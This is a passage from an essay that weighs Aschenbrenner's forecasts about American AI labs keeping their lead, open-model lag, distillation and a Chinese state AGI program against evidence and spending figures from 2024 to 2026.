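- **A narrower reading.** The very best models are still closed, which is all he needed to be right about. Edison acknowledges this reading but rejects it, because the essay's recommendations depend on American secrets giving a lasting advantage.
- **The size of the gap.** One reader replied to Edison that open models were still far behind, and that investors would not put so much money into closed laboratories if they had no lasting advantage. Edison answered that investors may be paying for being first, which is different from being able to keep others out.
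- **Leaks through distillation.** He expected American laboratories to pull ahead only if they kept their secrets. If Chinese companies learned from American models' answers, then the secrets did leak, though not through spies. Edison replies that an advantage that anyone can copy by asking questions was never going to last.

Edison's case is stronger on the third argument. The guarded data centers and security clearances that Aschenbrenner wanted would not stop a paying customer from saving a model's answers. A lab can prevent that only by limiting who may use its models, which would cost it most of its revenue.

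The second defense is stronger than Edison acknowledges. When Aschenbrenner published, the best open model in Epoch's data was three points behind GPT-4o and seven behind Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 2026 the gap averaged eight points. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the lag has grown since R1. So the gap has widened somewhat, but a lead of four to ten months is far less than Aschenbrenner predicted when he wrote that American laboratories would be "way ahead".

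Edison would withdraw the verdict if the lag went back above about 18 months for two model generations in a row, or if open models turned out to owe much of their ability to distillation and American companies found a lasting way to block it. The first condition is rather generous to Edison, since Epoch has never recorded a lag that long.

### Aschenbrenner on a Chinese state program

Aschenbrenner also expected the Chinese government to recognize the importance of AGI within a few years. He thought it would then make AI the top priority of its spies and might build bigger data centers than the United States could. Harris rates most of Aschenbrenner's specific claims as correct, including those about the production of 7-nanometer chips, China's advantage in electricity, espionage and a government that was "waking up". Several of these were already true in 2024, so they are weak evidence of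 Aschenbrenner's ability to forecast.

Readers of the evaluation objected that the most important part had not happened. One saw little or no evidence of a Chinese push to train ever-larger models and noted that the government was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei. A government that believed AGI was a few years away would probably want every good chip it could get.

Later testimony supports that objection. The United States loosened its export controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips, according to Lohn. Lohn thinks China is running a different race, to get good, cheap models to as many people as possible, and that it would be a mistake to assume it shares the American fixation on the most capable ones. He also says China could be refusing the chips because it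 fears America would cut off the supply in a crisis, a reason that is equally consistent with a long race.

The United States also spent far more on AI than China, according to the available estimates. Recorded Future estimated in 2025 that Chinese government-led funds put about $16 billion a year into companies that probably work on AI. It estimated that the central government spent several billion more on research, roughly as much as the American government spent on civilian AI. Capital spending on AI in the United States was on course to pass $320 billion in 2025. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese ones, according to AI Index figures reported by Axios. Recorded Future has low confidence in its central government figure because China publishes little about such budgets, but the true amount would have to be many times larger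 to close the gap.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can say it is too early to judge. He did not name a year for the change, and a secret program would not appear in published budgets. One reader of Harris' evaluation doubted that outsiders would have seen enough evidence of espionage by now, even if a lot of espionage had taken place.

That defense is fair for espionage, since a successful theft may stay secret for years, but it is weaker for data centers. A 100-gigawatt program like the one he described would need so many power plants and chips that it would be hard to hide, and Huawei was still making only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. His forecast of a state-led Chinese push had not come true by the middle of that year. It still could, and an early sign would be China suddenly becoming willing to buy American chips in bulk.
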